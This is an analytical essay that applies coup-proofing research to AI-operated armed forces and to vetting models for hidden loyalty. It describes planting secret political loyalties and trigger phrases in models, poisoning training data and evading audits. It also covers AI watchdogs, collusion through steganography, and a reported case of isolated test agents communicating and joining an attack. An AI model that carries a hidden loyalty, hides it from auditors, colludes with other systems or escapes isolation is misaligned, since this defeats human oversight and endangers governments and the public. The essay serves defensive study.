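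*Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth, 2016) reviews research that seems to conflict with this finding. Philip Roessler, who also studied sub-Saharan Africa, found that coup attempts became less likely once a ruler had expelled rival leaders and their ethnic groups from the regime. The two findings are compatible if the danger comes mainly during the change, while the threatened officers still command troops. People shut out of the regime can no longer stage a coup, but they can still start a rebellion. Roessler argues that rulers accept a higher risk of civil war in exchange for a lower risk of a coup.

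Rulers seem to understand when a purge is dangerous. Sudduth's later study, *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2017), argues that dictators purge when their rivals are temporarily too weak to retaliate, such as soon after a successful coup, and hold off when the threat is greatest. Saddam Hussein began a massive purge of the Baath Party the month after he became president.

This makes it hard to measure how much purges help. If rulers choose safe moments, a quiet year after a purge may be due more to the timing than to the purge. There is also a bias in the other direction, because frightened rulers purge more. Sudduth's review cites a comparison of Iraq, where a high risk of coups led Saddam Hussein to purge his officers and replace them often, with North Vietnam, whose leaders felt safe and relaxed their political controls. A simple count could therefore make purges look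 useless merely because the regimes that use them were already in more danger.

### Loyalty against competence

A regime that promotes people for loyalty tends to end up with less skilled people. Sudduth notes that officers have little reason to learn to lead troops if their careers depend on politics, and that Saddam Hussein at times punished able commanders to keep them from becoming too strong.

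A ruler may have to give up some competence to get loyal officers. In the model that the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin present in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), a competent adviser is better at judging whether a plot will succeed, so he can betray the ruler when the odds are good. A mediocre adviser is safer to employ because he cannot tell a strong plot from a weak one. Vulnerable rulers face more plots that could succeed, so they give up more competence. Alexei Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships* (2016) attributes the trade-off to subordinates' prospects under the next ruler. An able subordinate can expect a good post, while a mediocre one owes everything to the present ruler and will defend him.

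Egorov and Sonin's argument appears to contradict Quinlivan's view that military expertise helps prevent coups. Both start from the fact that a skilled officer accurately judges a coup's chances of success. Quinlivan is describing regimes with strong guard forces, where an accurate estimate discourages an officer from attempting a coup. If the guard is weak, an officer can use the same skill to judge when to strike.

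Zakharov's mechanism has no clear equivalent in software because a model has no career to protect, though its supplier has a business to protect. Egorov and Sonin's mechanism may carry over. A more capable model with a hidden loyalty could be better at recognising a real opportunity to act on it and at hiding it until then. A government might therefore prefer an older, weaker model that researchers understand well, even though its weapons would be less effective.

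### Signals that are costly to fake

A sign of loyalty is useful only if disloyal people find it harder to produce than loyal people do. Suppose a command is worth V to an officer, and that a loyal officer loses c by giving a certain proof of loyalty, while a disloyal officer loses C. The proof separates them if c < V < C, because only the loyal officer will then give it.

Public praise of the ruler is weak evidence of loyalty, since anyone can offer it. An officer who reports a plot among his own relatives gives much stronger evidence, because a real plotter would be destroying his own allies. Long service despite many chances to defect is also informative, since a disloyal officer would have to give up years of his life to fake it. Other signals are taking part in the regime's crimes, which gives an officer reason to fear any successor, and keeping his family in the capital, within the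 ruler's reach. None of these signals is certain, but a disloyal officer would have to sacrifice something he values to send any of them.

For a model, c and C are both close to zero. It can produce any number of oaths without compromising whatever aims it has. A record of faithful missions is weaker evidence than it would be for an officer, because a model with a hidden loyalty loses nothing by serving faithfully until it receives a signal. The closest thing a model has to a life history is its training record, which its developers hold.

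### Tracing how developers made a model

Vetting a model starts with its training record, which may show where a loyalty was planted. Forethought recommends giving auditors the training data, the training code, the code that generated the data, and the full history of changes to that code. Planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques, which are easier for auditors to notice when they can read all of this. Developers can also make sabotage harder by dividing the work among separate teams and having several people review every piece of code.

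In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggests a stricter check. Two parties that distrust each other could train the model separately on the same data and confirm that they get the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Shulman thinks this is too optimistic. People have deliberately slipped vulnerabilities into open-source projects that anyone could inspect, so even a record of every change and every team meeting might not expose a saboteur. He still wants the records because each one gives a saboteur another chance to make a mistake. Retraining would also miss a loyalty hidden in the data, because it will reappear in the second copy.

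In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. The model encouraged violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The training set held about 60,000 artificial conversations, some of which taught the model to refuse when the user's situation was slightly different or when a different politician stood to gain. This made the loyalty very selective. It appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 1% of those that involved another politician.

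Lamerton and Roger then diluted the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random samples from each mixture. When one conversation in eight was harmful, seven samples got the highest concern rating, and five of those came from the harmful set. When one in thirty-two was harmful, three samples got that rating, and one came from the harmful set. On average, 100 samples would contain about twelve harmful conversations in the first mixture and three in the second, so the samples with the highest rating included roughly a third to two-fifths of them. That is enough to be useful, because one confirmed harmful conversation justifies searching the whole set.

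The numbers are small, however, and these conversations openly encouraged political violence. A careful saboteur would write something less conspicuous. Lamerton and Roger warn that newer methods can pass a trait to a model through innocent-looking data, which might defeat this kind of monitoring entirely.

### Auditing the finished model

The next step is an alignment audit of the model itself. So far, success has depended heavily on how much access the auditors had.

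In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model to seek high scores from the software that grades answers during training, even by exploiting that software's errors. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange text with the model, did not.

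Lamerton and Roger tested auditors who had no access to the model's internals but knew progressively more about what to look for. At first the auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives, then that they were looking for a loyalty, and finally either what kind of user triggered it or which politician it served. They asked direct questions, wrote the opening of an answer for the model to continue, and had the model write both sides of a conversation. Without the politician's name, the auditors collected 3,150 responses from seven versions of the model, and none revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew what kind of user triggered it.

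Knowing the name of the person the model secretly served helped somewhat. With the name, direct questioning drew a revealing answer in 17% of tries on one version, and no technique did better on any other version. On versions trained with diluted data, the best rate was about 3%. An auditor can improve these odds by asking repeatedly. At 17% per try, ten independent tries give an 84% chance of at least one revealing answer. At 3%, it takes around 75 tries to reach a 90% chance. A government can list the people a military model might secretly serve, such as the supplier's chief executive, senior generals or a foreign leader, and test each name.

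Vetting would also need a clean model, one with no planted loyalty, for comparison. Lamerton and Roger gave Petri, an automated auditing program, the politician's identity and the trigger, then used it to hold longer conversations with the models. Human readers found the planted behaviour in 40% to 50% of the conversations with the three main trained models. But the smallest model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal. Without that comparison, an auditor could have wrongly concluded that a clean model had a planted loyalty.

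The number of conversations needed to test every plausible name with every plausible trigger grows quickly. Twenty names, fifty triggers and twenty conversations per pair would require 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of brute-force search impractical even for a moderately broad list, so auditors would have to start with the most likely threats.

Access to a model's internals may help an auditor more than asking additional questions. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity detected sleeper agents, though it is not known whether this works on models whose makers trained them to evade it. Lamerton and Roger did not try such methods themselves. Their largest model was also small by 2026 standards, and it gave advice in conversation, which is very different from directing a drone. A military auditor would have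 to watch what a model does with sensor data and orders as well as what it writes. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Laboratory results may also overstate how well auditors can detect hidden loyalties. Researchers can plant only the loyalties they already know how to create, so a method that finds these may miss ones planted by a better-equipped saboteur.

Forethought prefers independent outsiders as auditors, but suggests that if a company refuses them full access, its own staff should do the deeper inspection while outsiders do a more limited one. That compromise is weak if the company's leaders are the people under suspicion. A harder problem arises if one company is far ahead of its rivals, because its own AI systems may then be the only tools good enough to inspect its models. If those systems share the hidden loyalty, they could approve a disloyal model.

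### Matching the copies in the field

An audit examines one copy of a model, but an army may run thousands. Forethought recommends confirming that the copies are the same by taking a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training, storing it in several safe places and checking it regularly. The fingerprint is usually a hash, a short code calculated from a file of any size. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code.

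If the auditors take the fingerprint again, they can tell whether anyone altered the model between training and inspection, and they can compare every later copy with the one they examined. But a matching fingerprint does not mean that the model is loyal, because if someone planted a loyalty to another party during training, every copy will have it and still match.

Inspectors should not rely only on the weapon's own computer to report what it is running, because a compromised computer could report the correct code while running something else. They need to read the stored weights themselves or rely on hardware that resists tampering. They should also check add-on weights, standing instructions and control software. Shulman points out that the software around a model can contain ordinary backdoors. Lamerton and Roger planted their loyalty by training a small set of add-on weights, which leaves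 the original weights unchanged, so a fingerprint of the original file would still have matched unless somebody had merged the two.

After each update, the whole vetting process has to start again with the new training data. A routine navigation update could carry a planted loyalty, and the fingerprint cannot show whether the update is harmless because any update changes it. A weapon that keeps learning in the field would fail every fingerprint comparison. An army can avoid this by turning off learning in deployed weapons, collecting their data centrally and auditing each new version before release. In wartime, commanders would be tempted to skip the audit when an enemy's new tactic made an update urgent.

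### A supplier's code word

Shulman worries that a contractor could use a code word to make the United States military work for the contractor instead, and gives Google and Microsoft as examples. He contrasts this with Boeing, which would have far less to gain from hiding sabotage in its products. A hidden fault might make an aircraft crash, whereas a contractor with a hidden password to an automated army might be able to overthrow the government.

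Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a code word because nobody would say it by accident. A four-word phrase drawn at random from a list of 10,000 words has 10 million billion possibilities. An auditor who tried a million phrases a second would need more than 300 years to try them all. The signal could also be an image or a pattern of radio pulses, which would make the search even longer.

Lamerton and Roger planted a code phrase for comparison. When the user typed a set sentence about being fed up with a sunset, the model declared its love for the politician. The phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, whereas the broader loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000. It looks much easier to teach a model to respond to a code phrase than to recognise when its sponsor would benefit. At one stage the model also made the declaration in reply to 21% of inputs that did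 not contain the phrase, but with further training this fell to 1%. These stray declarations might expose a saboteur who stopped training early, but probably not one who continued.

A saboteur may not have to work for the supplier. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents, placed among the enormous amount of text used in early training, were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. Those backdoors were simple, and obeying a command to seize a capital would require much more complex behavior. Even so, protecting the training data is a separate security task.

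Shulman compares the problem to finding flaws in commercial software. Russian and Chinese security agencies can examine Windows and may find some flaws, but they cannot find them all. He calls for research into how to find hidden triggers and how to make them harmless without finding them. A developer might retrain the model so that no trigger can control it, or let several models vote on each action. Retraining has a mixed record. Lamerton and Roger cite experiments in which backdoors survived safety training and some attempts to remove them only hid them better. Voting helps only if the models do not all respond to the same trigger, which is one reason to buy from several suppliers.

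### One model in ten thousand units

Vetting that is good enough for officers may be inadequate for a model. If 1% of 10,000 officers are disloyal and vetting catches 80% of those 100, about 20 disloyal officers remain in service. Now suppose that an army uses one model to run 10,000 units, and that the model had a 1% chance of being disloyal before it passed an equally good test. The chance that it is disloyal falls to about 0.2%, but if it is, all 10,000 units are disloyal.

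| Force | Average number disloyal | Chance that none is disloyal | Chance that 1,000 or more are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 officers, vetted one by one | about 20 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10,000 units running one vetted model | about 20 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The average level of disloyalty is nearly the same in both armies, but the danger differs. The army of officers almost certainly contains some traitors, but they are scattered among thousands of loyal colleagues and unsure of one another. The automated army is probably entirely loyal, but there is a 1 in 500 chance that it is entirely disloyal, with no loyal units to resist.

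Further audits reduce the risk only if they catch what earlier ones missed. If a second audit independently catches 80% of the disloyal models that pass the first, the chance of disloyalty falls to about 0.04%. If both audits use the same method and have the same blind spot, it stays at 0.2%. An audit that never detects the relevant loyalty, like the conversations Lamerton and Roger tried without the politician's name, leaves the chance at the original 1%.

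Updates increase the risk. If each of ten successive versions has an independent 1% chance of being disloyal, and the same test catches 80% of disloyal versions, the chance that at least one enters service is about 2%. An army that updates its weapons every month would go through ten versions within a year.

The figures of 1% and 80% are illustrations, and nobody has measured the rate for military models. The Iraqi sheikhs' oaths show that real officers are not fully independent either, though members of a tribe can still refuse to follow their sheikh.

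### What inspection can and cannot replace

Vetting a model has advantages over vetting an officer. Auditors can simulate the same coup a thousand times with small changes and compare the results. They can restore the model to an earlier state so that it has no memory of the previous test, and they can study its internal activity while it responds to an unlawful order. A security service vetting an officer has only one life history to study, and much of what it learns is rumour.

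Replacing an AI should also be easier than replacing officers. The officers in Harkness's study resisted because they stood to lose their posts, and deleting a copy of an AI doesn't leave behind someone with a grievance and contacts, as dismissing an officer does. If a government can change the software while the weapons are in a depot and unable to fire, it also doesn't have to wait for its rivals to be weak, as Sudduth's dictators do. It does need a vetted replacement in reserve. Otherwise, if it discovers a hidden loyalty, it must choose between keeping a force it can't trust and having no force. A replacement from the same supplier may have the same loyalty.

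Life histories and family ties were unreliable and bound soldiers to a ruler more than to a constitution, so losing them matters less than losing the independence of individual soldiers. Without that independence, the audit has to be right about the one model that runs the force. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 give no reason to expect this from auditors who can only talk to the model. A government that buys such a model should make access to the weights, the training data and the history of changes a condition of the contract, since a supplier has little reason to grant it after the sale.

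## Dividing force between rival services

A government that runs its whole army on one model has no force left to resist with if its auditors miss a hidden loyalty in that model. Counterbalancing limits the damage by keeping other forces that can fight one that turns against the government. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement*, calls this the most widely used coup-proofing measure. Evidence from human armies suggests that it helps defeat coups, but mostly because members of the rival force have their own reasons to fight back, which machines may lack.

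### De Bruin's evidence

Quinlivan looked only at regimes that had survived. To compare them with regimes that fell, Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, needed to know which forces each state had. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin, 2021) describes her use of more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, press reports and other sources. Her State Security Forces dataset (De Bruin, 2021) covers 375 forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. It records who commands, staffs and equips each force and where the force operates, which shows whether it could act as a counterweight. Presidential guards, militarised police, secret police and civilian militias can all count as counterweights if they are outside the regular military command.

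De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coups succeed less often against rulers who counterbalance the military with rival armed forces. But these rulers do not face fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force.

De Bruin also examined sixteen coup attempts in detail to find out why counterweights help. Twelve failed and four succeeded, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book. The rulers in these cases include Daniel arap Moi of Kenya, King Hassan II of Morocco and Manuel Noriega of Panama.

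Dividing the force may make a coup harder to organise. Officers of a single army meet regularly without arousing suspicion, while the heads of rival services rarely do. Plotters may therefore have to announce that another service supports them before it has agreed.

The other explanation is that a counterweight, such as a presidential guard, has little reason to believe plotters who promise that it will keep its pay and status after a coup. Nothing forces the plotters to keep that promise once they are in power, and they have a motive to disband the guard because the ousted ruler could use it to stage a rebellion. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In the formula for a soldier's choice, it reduces W, the gain from joining a successful coup. If W falls to 0 while the loss from a failed coup stays at 4, the soldier has no reason to join, however likely the coup is to succeed.

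De Bruin's cases point mainly to the commitment problem and less to difficulty in coordinating. Some soldiers resist a coup because they expect to lose their position if it succeeds. She also checked whether rulers with counterweights had weaker armies, which might be worse at staging coups. Military strength was only weakly correlated with either counterbalancing or the success of coups.

The book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. It does not cover self-coups. A presidential guard's fear of demotion gives it a reason to fight a rebellious general but not the president.

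### When a new force provokes a coup

Officers resent losing influence and money to a new service, and some may attempt a coup before it is ready. Whether a ruler should accept this risk depends on how much the new service raises the chance of an attempt and how much it lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Since 1950, attempts have occurred in about 4% of country-years and about half have succeeded, so 100 average countries would have about two successful coups a year. Suppose, as an illustration, that new counterweights double the chance of an attempt for one year and permanently cut the success rate from 50% to 30%. The 100 countries would then have 2.4 successful coups in the first year and 1.2 in each later year, for a total of 3.6 after two years instead of 4. If the success rate fell only to 45%, they would have 3.6 successful coups in the first year and 1.8 in each later year,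 and it would take nine years to make up for the extra coups in the first.

The effect of a counterweight may also depend on the kind of force. De Bruin compared four rulers who built new counterweights in the 1960s and 1970s. Kwame Nkrumah created a presidential guard in Ghana, and Modibo Keita created a popular militia in Mali. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police, and only these two succeeded. In her wider data, coup attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a militia or an intelligence service, but she found no statistically significant change after a ruler created a presidential guard or militarised police force. This pattern fits Mali, Sierra Leone and Cuba better than Ghana, though the insignificant result does not show that creating a presidential guard is safe.

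De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out that attempts rise because rulers create a guard when they sense a plot, in which case the coup might have come anyway. Rulers may also choose when to act, as Sudduth found with purges. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) takes up the same issue for counterbalancing, starting from the view that a dictator must time the move well to split his forces without provoking the army.

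The resentment would carry over to a human army that sees its government building an AI-operated service. Officers would have good reason to think that the machines will replace them as well as watch them. Based on De Bruin's findings, the year after the government announces such a service could be the dangerous one, even if the machines are perfectly loyal. An AI service would probably not resent a new AI rival, because nothing in an ordinary model's design gives it a budget or a career to defend. The people who run the service might resent the rival, however.

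### When the coup fails and the fighting goes on

A counterweight that resists may turn a quick coup into a long war. De Bruin (2016), in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, estimates that about 25% of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup. Most coups do not lead to civil war, but she finds that the risk of escalation is higher where an armed counterweight exists. She contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless 1963 coup with its 1965 coup, which grew into a civil war.

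She argues that escalation is most likely where several independent forces are stationed near the centres of power. Quinlivan's counterweights had to be stationed there to reach the points that a plotter would try to capture. A designer therefore cannot place forces where they can stop coups without also risking war.

Automation could make this risk worse. The officers Singh interviewed were reluctant to fire on fellow troops, and the losing side tended to give up. Two AI services might keep fighting in the middle of a capital until one had no working machines left. That prospect would deter a human plotter, who could not count on the guard giving up. But a government that builds an AI counterweight has to decide beforehand who can order it to stop, and how the machines will recognise a genuine order during a coup.

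### How many forces, and how equal

A simple count of military organisations doesn't reflect their sizes, so researchers often calculate an "effective number" instead. They square each organisation's share of total strength, add the squares and divide 1 by the sum. A country whose army has 90% of the strength and whose guard has 10% has 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, effective forces, while a country with two equal forces has 2.

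Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, argue that dividing the armed forces lowers coup risk only up to a point. Rival organisations make it harder to coordinate a coup, but they also polarise the armed forces. Böhmelt and Pilster therefore expected a U-shaped relationship, with coup risk falling until there are about two equally strong organisations and then rising again. Data for 1975 to 1999 strongly supported this for coup attempts but not for their outcomes.

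De Bruin found almost the reverse, with counterbalancing affecting the outcomes of coup attempts but not their number. A 2012 study by Jonathan Powell, cited in Jin's review, found that the effective number of ground forces made no significant difference to attempts or successes, while the presence of paramilitary forces reduced both. Jin attributes such differences partly to researchers counting different forces and using different data sources. Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg wished that De Bruin's book had compared the old and new measures directly. His own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing gives rulers more time while the underlying risk stays high.

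De Bruin's result on outcomes is the better guide for AI-operated forces. She counts forces outside the army's command, which is what a designer would build, and her case studies trace how those forces affected particular coups. The U shape is harder to apply to AI services because it depends on how human organisations act together and how rivalry divides them. It does not show that a government should stop at two AI services, though there may be other reasons to do so, such as the expense and lost fighting power of duplication.

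### What would make an AI service resist

Human guards can work out for themselves that a coup threatens their jobs, even if the president has been captured and the telephones are not working. An AI service may have no comparable institutional interest to protect, so its designers would have to supply a substitute.

The simplest substitute is an order from the government to resist. This fails if the plotters first trap the person who would give it, as the presidential guard did in Niger in 2023. It also fails in a self-coup, because the person entitled to order resistance is carrying out the takeover.

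A counterweight service could have standing orders to oppose any armed unit that enters the parliament without the speaker's consent, so it would not need a last-minute order. But its machines would have to recognise such an entry from cameras, radio traffic and messages, all of which a plotter can falsify. The plotter might fake an attack to make the counterweight storm the building itself.

Developers could instead train the service to protect constitutional government in general, in the spirit of Shulman's proposal. That would cover cases no one wrote down, but auditors would have to verify this commitment with the same imperfect methods they use on the main force.

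A counterweight force made up of humans can itself become a threat, as Rifaat al-Asad's Defense Companies did in Syria, because a commander with his own army may want to rule. An AI-operated service with no institutional interests removes part of that danger, although its human commander may still want to rule.

If AI services have no reason of their own to resist a coup, dividing them protects the government only by making it harder for them to coordinate one. De Bruin found this to be the weaker mechanism among humans. It could be weaker still among machines that exchange messages faster than anyone can read them. A government that divides an AI-operated army should therefore ask what would make each part resist a coup, and should not assume that separate uniforms and budgets will be enough.

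### Buying from several suppliers

Dividing an army offers little protection if one company can plant the same loyalty in the AI systems of every part. Forethought therefore proposes that governments develop military AI with more than one provider. In one version, which it calls "balance of production", the government buys autonomous military systems from enough providers that none could enable a coup by subverting its own products.

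Forethought adds that having several manufacturers is not enough. If they all use AI from one project (a single developer of advanced models), that project could subvert all their products at once. The rule therefore covers both the AI that pilots the weapons and the AI that helps design them. Three drone makers would break the rule if one developer's model flew all their aircraft, or if three different models flew the aircraft but engineers had used one developer's AI to write all the control software.

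The proposal depends on several developers having similar ability. Forethought points out that their systems could then monitor one another wherever the stakes are high, which limits the harm one disloyal supplier can do. If a single project has a large lead, the others may be unable to recognise what its systems are doing. Some people want to merge advanced AI development into one national project, which could reduce racing between companies and improve security against theft. Forethought accepts these benefits but warns that the government and the army would then depend on a single supplier. It suggests that a central project might at least let several organisations sell access to its models. That would help competition, but a hidden loyalty in the underlying model would still reach every buyer.

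How a government divides the work among suppliers matters as much as how many suppliers it has. If one company supplies all the aircraft and another all the ground vehicles, each may be unopposed in the part of a coup that depends on its machines. Location matters too, because a supplier with 20% of the national force could still have all the units around the capital. A sensible reading of Forethought's rule is that no supplier should be able to defeat the others in any place that a plotter would need to hold.

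Using more suppliers also raises the chance that at least one is disloyal. If each has an independent 5% chance of producing a system that turns against the government, the chance that at least one does is 9.8% with two suppliers and 14.3% with three. The government trades a small risk of losing everything for a larger risk of fighting part of its own army. De Bruin found a similar pattern in human forces, where counterweights make a successful coup less likely and a civil war more likely.

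Interest in changing suppliers has since grown for a different reason. In early 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, chiefly for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose in response that armies treat every commercial model as a replaceable part. The state would own the software that assigns tasks to models, applies restrictions, keeps records and authorises action. Their test is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

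Wei and Shu address a supplier's leverage over the government, not hidden loyalty, and their argument is conceptual and promotes their own framework. An army could pass their test and still break Forethought's rule by running one model everywhere and keeping a second in reserve. The reserve model would help after someone discovers a problem, but it would provide no opposition on the day of a coup. The two proposals are compatible, though, because an army that can connect any approved model to its weapons can more easily run several at once. Every service would then share the same control software, and a plotter who took it over might not need to subvert the models.

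### AI watchdogs with a reward for proof

The idea of applying coup-proofing to AI systems themselves goes back at least to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. The paper discusses many arguments a developer might use in one, a few of which rely on incentives. These apply to an AI system that would misbehave if it could get away with it but judges the risk too high.

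Suppose such a system values a successful takeover at U, its ordinary situation at d, and being caught at c. If q is the chance of being caught, the system behaves itself as long as

d > (1 − q)U + qc, which means q > (U − d)/(U − c).

Clymer and colleagues use "coup-proofing" to mean trying to raise q by having AI systems keep one another in check. They describe an AI police force of "watchdogs" that supervise the "workers" doing ordinary tasks. A watchdog earns a reward for convincingly demonstrating that a worker or another watchdog has attempted something unacceptable, and incurs a penalty for a false or unjustified report.

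The argument holds only if developers can model the systems' goals and predict whether the systems would work together to cause harm under the chosen arrangement.

To meet the condition about motives, Clymer and colleagues suggest training a system to care about a number that its overseers control. In their example, the number is 0.9 by default, rises to at most 1 for good work and drops to 0 if the system is caught in a serious offence. A successful offence can therefore raise the number by at most 0.1, so a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter the system. If the system instead wanted something that only a takeover could provide, and valued it 100 times as much as its ordinary situation, the overseers would need a 99% chance of catching it. The method therefore works only if training produces a system that cares only about the number, and developers would need separate evidence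 that it does.

Clymer and colleagues see two practical problems. People may be unable to check the watchdogs' accusations reliably, and watchdogs and workers may cooperate to collect more reward. For example, a worker could commit a harmless offence so that a watchdog can report it. To discourage such cooperation, developers could train the systems to have unrelated goals and arrange the work so that a harmful plan needs many participants.

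The proposers rate the argument strong for practicality, since a moderately convincing version would not need major research advances. They rate its maximum strength as moderate, because the argument depends entirely on developers having understood the systems' motives. They also rate its scalability, or how well it would hold up for more powerful systems, as moderate, since a system far more capable than humans might evade the incentives altogether. These ratings are the proposers' own judgement, and they did not test the proposal.

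An army would also have difficulty setting the penalty, because it determines how sure a watchdog must be before it reports. If the reward for a proven report is r and the penalty for a rejected one is f, reporting is worthwhile when the chance of proving the case exceeds f/(r + f). If f is four times r, the watchdog stays silent unless it is 80% sure, which may be too late in a coup that lasts a few hours. If f is a quarter of r, it will report at 20%, and most of its alarms could be false. A government might handle this by letting an early warning trigger something mild, such as a halt to troop movements, and giving the reward only after a proper investigation.

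The AI watchdog also lacks the motive that De Bruin found in human guards. A presidential guard has reason to resist a coup because it cannot trust a plotter's promise to keep it on. A plotter who seizes the computer that issues the watchdog's rewards can deliver them immediately and in full, so this commitment problem disappears. Clymer and colleagues mention cryptographic reward tokens, which would make it harder for a system to tamper with its own reward. To protect against a coup, the keys for issuing these tokens would also have to be out of reach of the head of state and the army's commanders.

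### Collusion between AI systems

Later work has looked more closely at the danger that watchdogs and workers cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude. The paper notes that more and more proposals for safer AI depend on one system checking another, and it lists collusion as one way these arrangements could fail. One method of collusion it identifies is steganography, in which agents hide messages inside innocent-looking content that an overseer might read without noticing them.

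Closely related models in two services might collude by acting alike, without planning it in advance or exchanging any message that an overseer could intercept.

AI systems can also communicate when their operators believe they cannot. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The setting was not military and all the agents belonged to one developer, so the case does not show how systems from rival suppliers would behave. But it is a reason to test the separation between AI services under realistic conditions instead of accepting a network diagram as proof.

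### How shared causes undo division

Engineers who install a backup often ask how likely it is to fail along with the original. A simple formula for two services is

chance that both turn = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is each service's chance of turning, and β is the share of that chance due to causes that affect both services at once. The term βp covers cases where both turn for a shared reason, and the squared term covers cases where they turn for separate reasons.

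| Share due to common causes (β) | Both of two services turn | All of three services turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

These figures assume that p is 5%. If the services are independent, adding a second one reduces the risk of losing the whole force from 5% to 0.25%. If β is 0.1, the second service still achieves about 90% of that reduction, but the remaining risk is 0.70%, nearly three times as high as with independent services. A third service lowers it only to 0.51%, because no number of services can bring it below βp, which is 0.5%. Keeping two services and halving β to 0.05 lowers the risk to 0.48%, which is slightly better than adding a third. With two services, shared causes account for most of the risk once β exceeds about 0.046.

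The formula simplifies by treating the services as equally likely to turn and by assuming that a common cause affects all of them, when a flaw might affect only two of three. It also counts two services as failing together even if they turn for opposing reasons. Two disloyal forces with different sponsors would probably start a disastrous fight with each other rather than act together.

Nobody knows the right value of β for military AI. Engineers can estimate it for pumps or valves from records of past failures, but no comparable record exists for armies of machines. A buyer can still look for likely shared causes of failure.

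The most obvious shared weakness is a common base model. Suppliers that adapt the same openly available model inherit whatever its developers or a saboteur put into it. Two apparently separate models may also be related because one company used the other's outputs to train its own. Developers also collect much of the same training data from the internet, so a saboteur who poisons a popular source can reach several of them. Suppliers may share contractors, chips, cloud providers or the simulators in which they train their systems. Forethought warns that both security flaws and hidden loyalties can extend across everything a single project supplies. A flaw in a shared radio or update service would let one hacker into both forces' systems, even if their models had nothing in common.

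A government could require each supplier to disclose these things and compare the answers, since suppliers often do not know what their competitors use. Having different auditors examine the models by different methods would also help. Training each model on separate data may reduce its quality, and suppliers will resist revealing trade secrets, so the government may have to accept some overlap. It should then count two heavily overlapping suppliers as closer to one supplier than to two.

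The shared cause in an unlawful order is the person who gives it. If both services obey the same president, β for that route is close to 1, and splitting the army between them adds almost no protection. Protection against a disloyal head of government has to come from the rules on who may command each service.

### Keeping a human counterweight

A unit of human soldiers shares few of these causes with an AI-operated force. A poisoned dataset cannot give soldiers a hidden loyalty, and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders. But they may still use the same radios, take orders from the same president and believe false reports from an AI system.

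Human soldiers also have the motive that De Bruin identified, possibly in a stronger form. A plotter with an obedient AI army does not need human troops, so he has no such reason to keep them content after the coup. Forethought notes that he could later replace even his closest supporters with machines. A guard that understands this has little to gain from joining him. Fear of replacement could also turn the guard against a government that openly plans to automate it, so a government that wants a human counterweight should make the guard's future secure.

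It is less certain that a human guard could win. Quinlivan's counterweights had to believe that they could face the regular army, and a guard that expects machines to destroy it within an hour may stand aside. Suppose the AI force and the human guard each have a 5% chance of turning and β is only 0.02. Both turn in about 0.34% of cases. But if a loyal guard stops a disloyal AI force only half the time, the chance of an unopposed or successful takeover rises to about 2.7%. That is about the same as with an AI counterweight that always wins when loyal but has a β of 0.5. A human guard therefore needs weapons that work against machines, and training to use them, for its independence to offer much protection.

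| Question | Human counterweight | AI counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Why would it resist? | Fear of demotion, duty, loyalty to the ruler | An order, its training or a reward |
| Can it act if the government is cut off? | Yes, on its own judgement | Only if its designers prepared for this |
| Does it share causes of failure with an AI army? | Few | Possibly many |
| Could it match an AI army in combat? | Uncertain | More likely |
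| Might it seek power itself? | Yes | Yes, through misaligned aims, a hidden loyalty or its commander |

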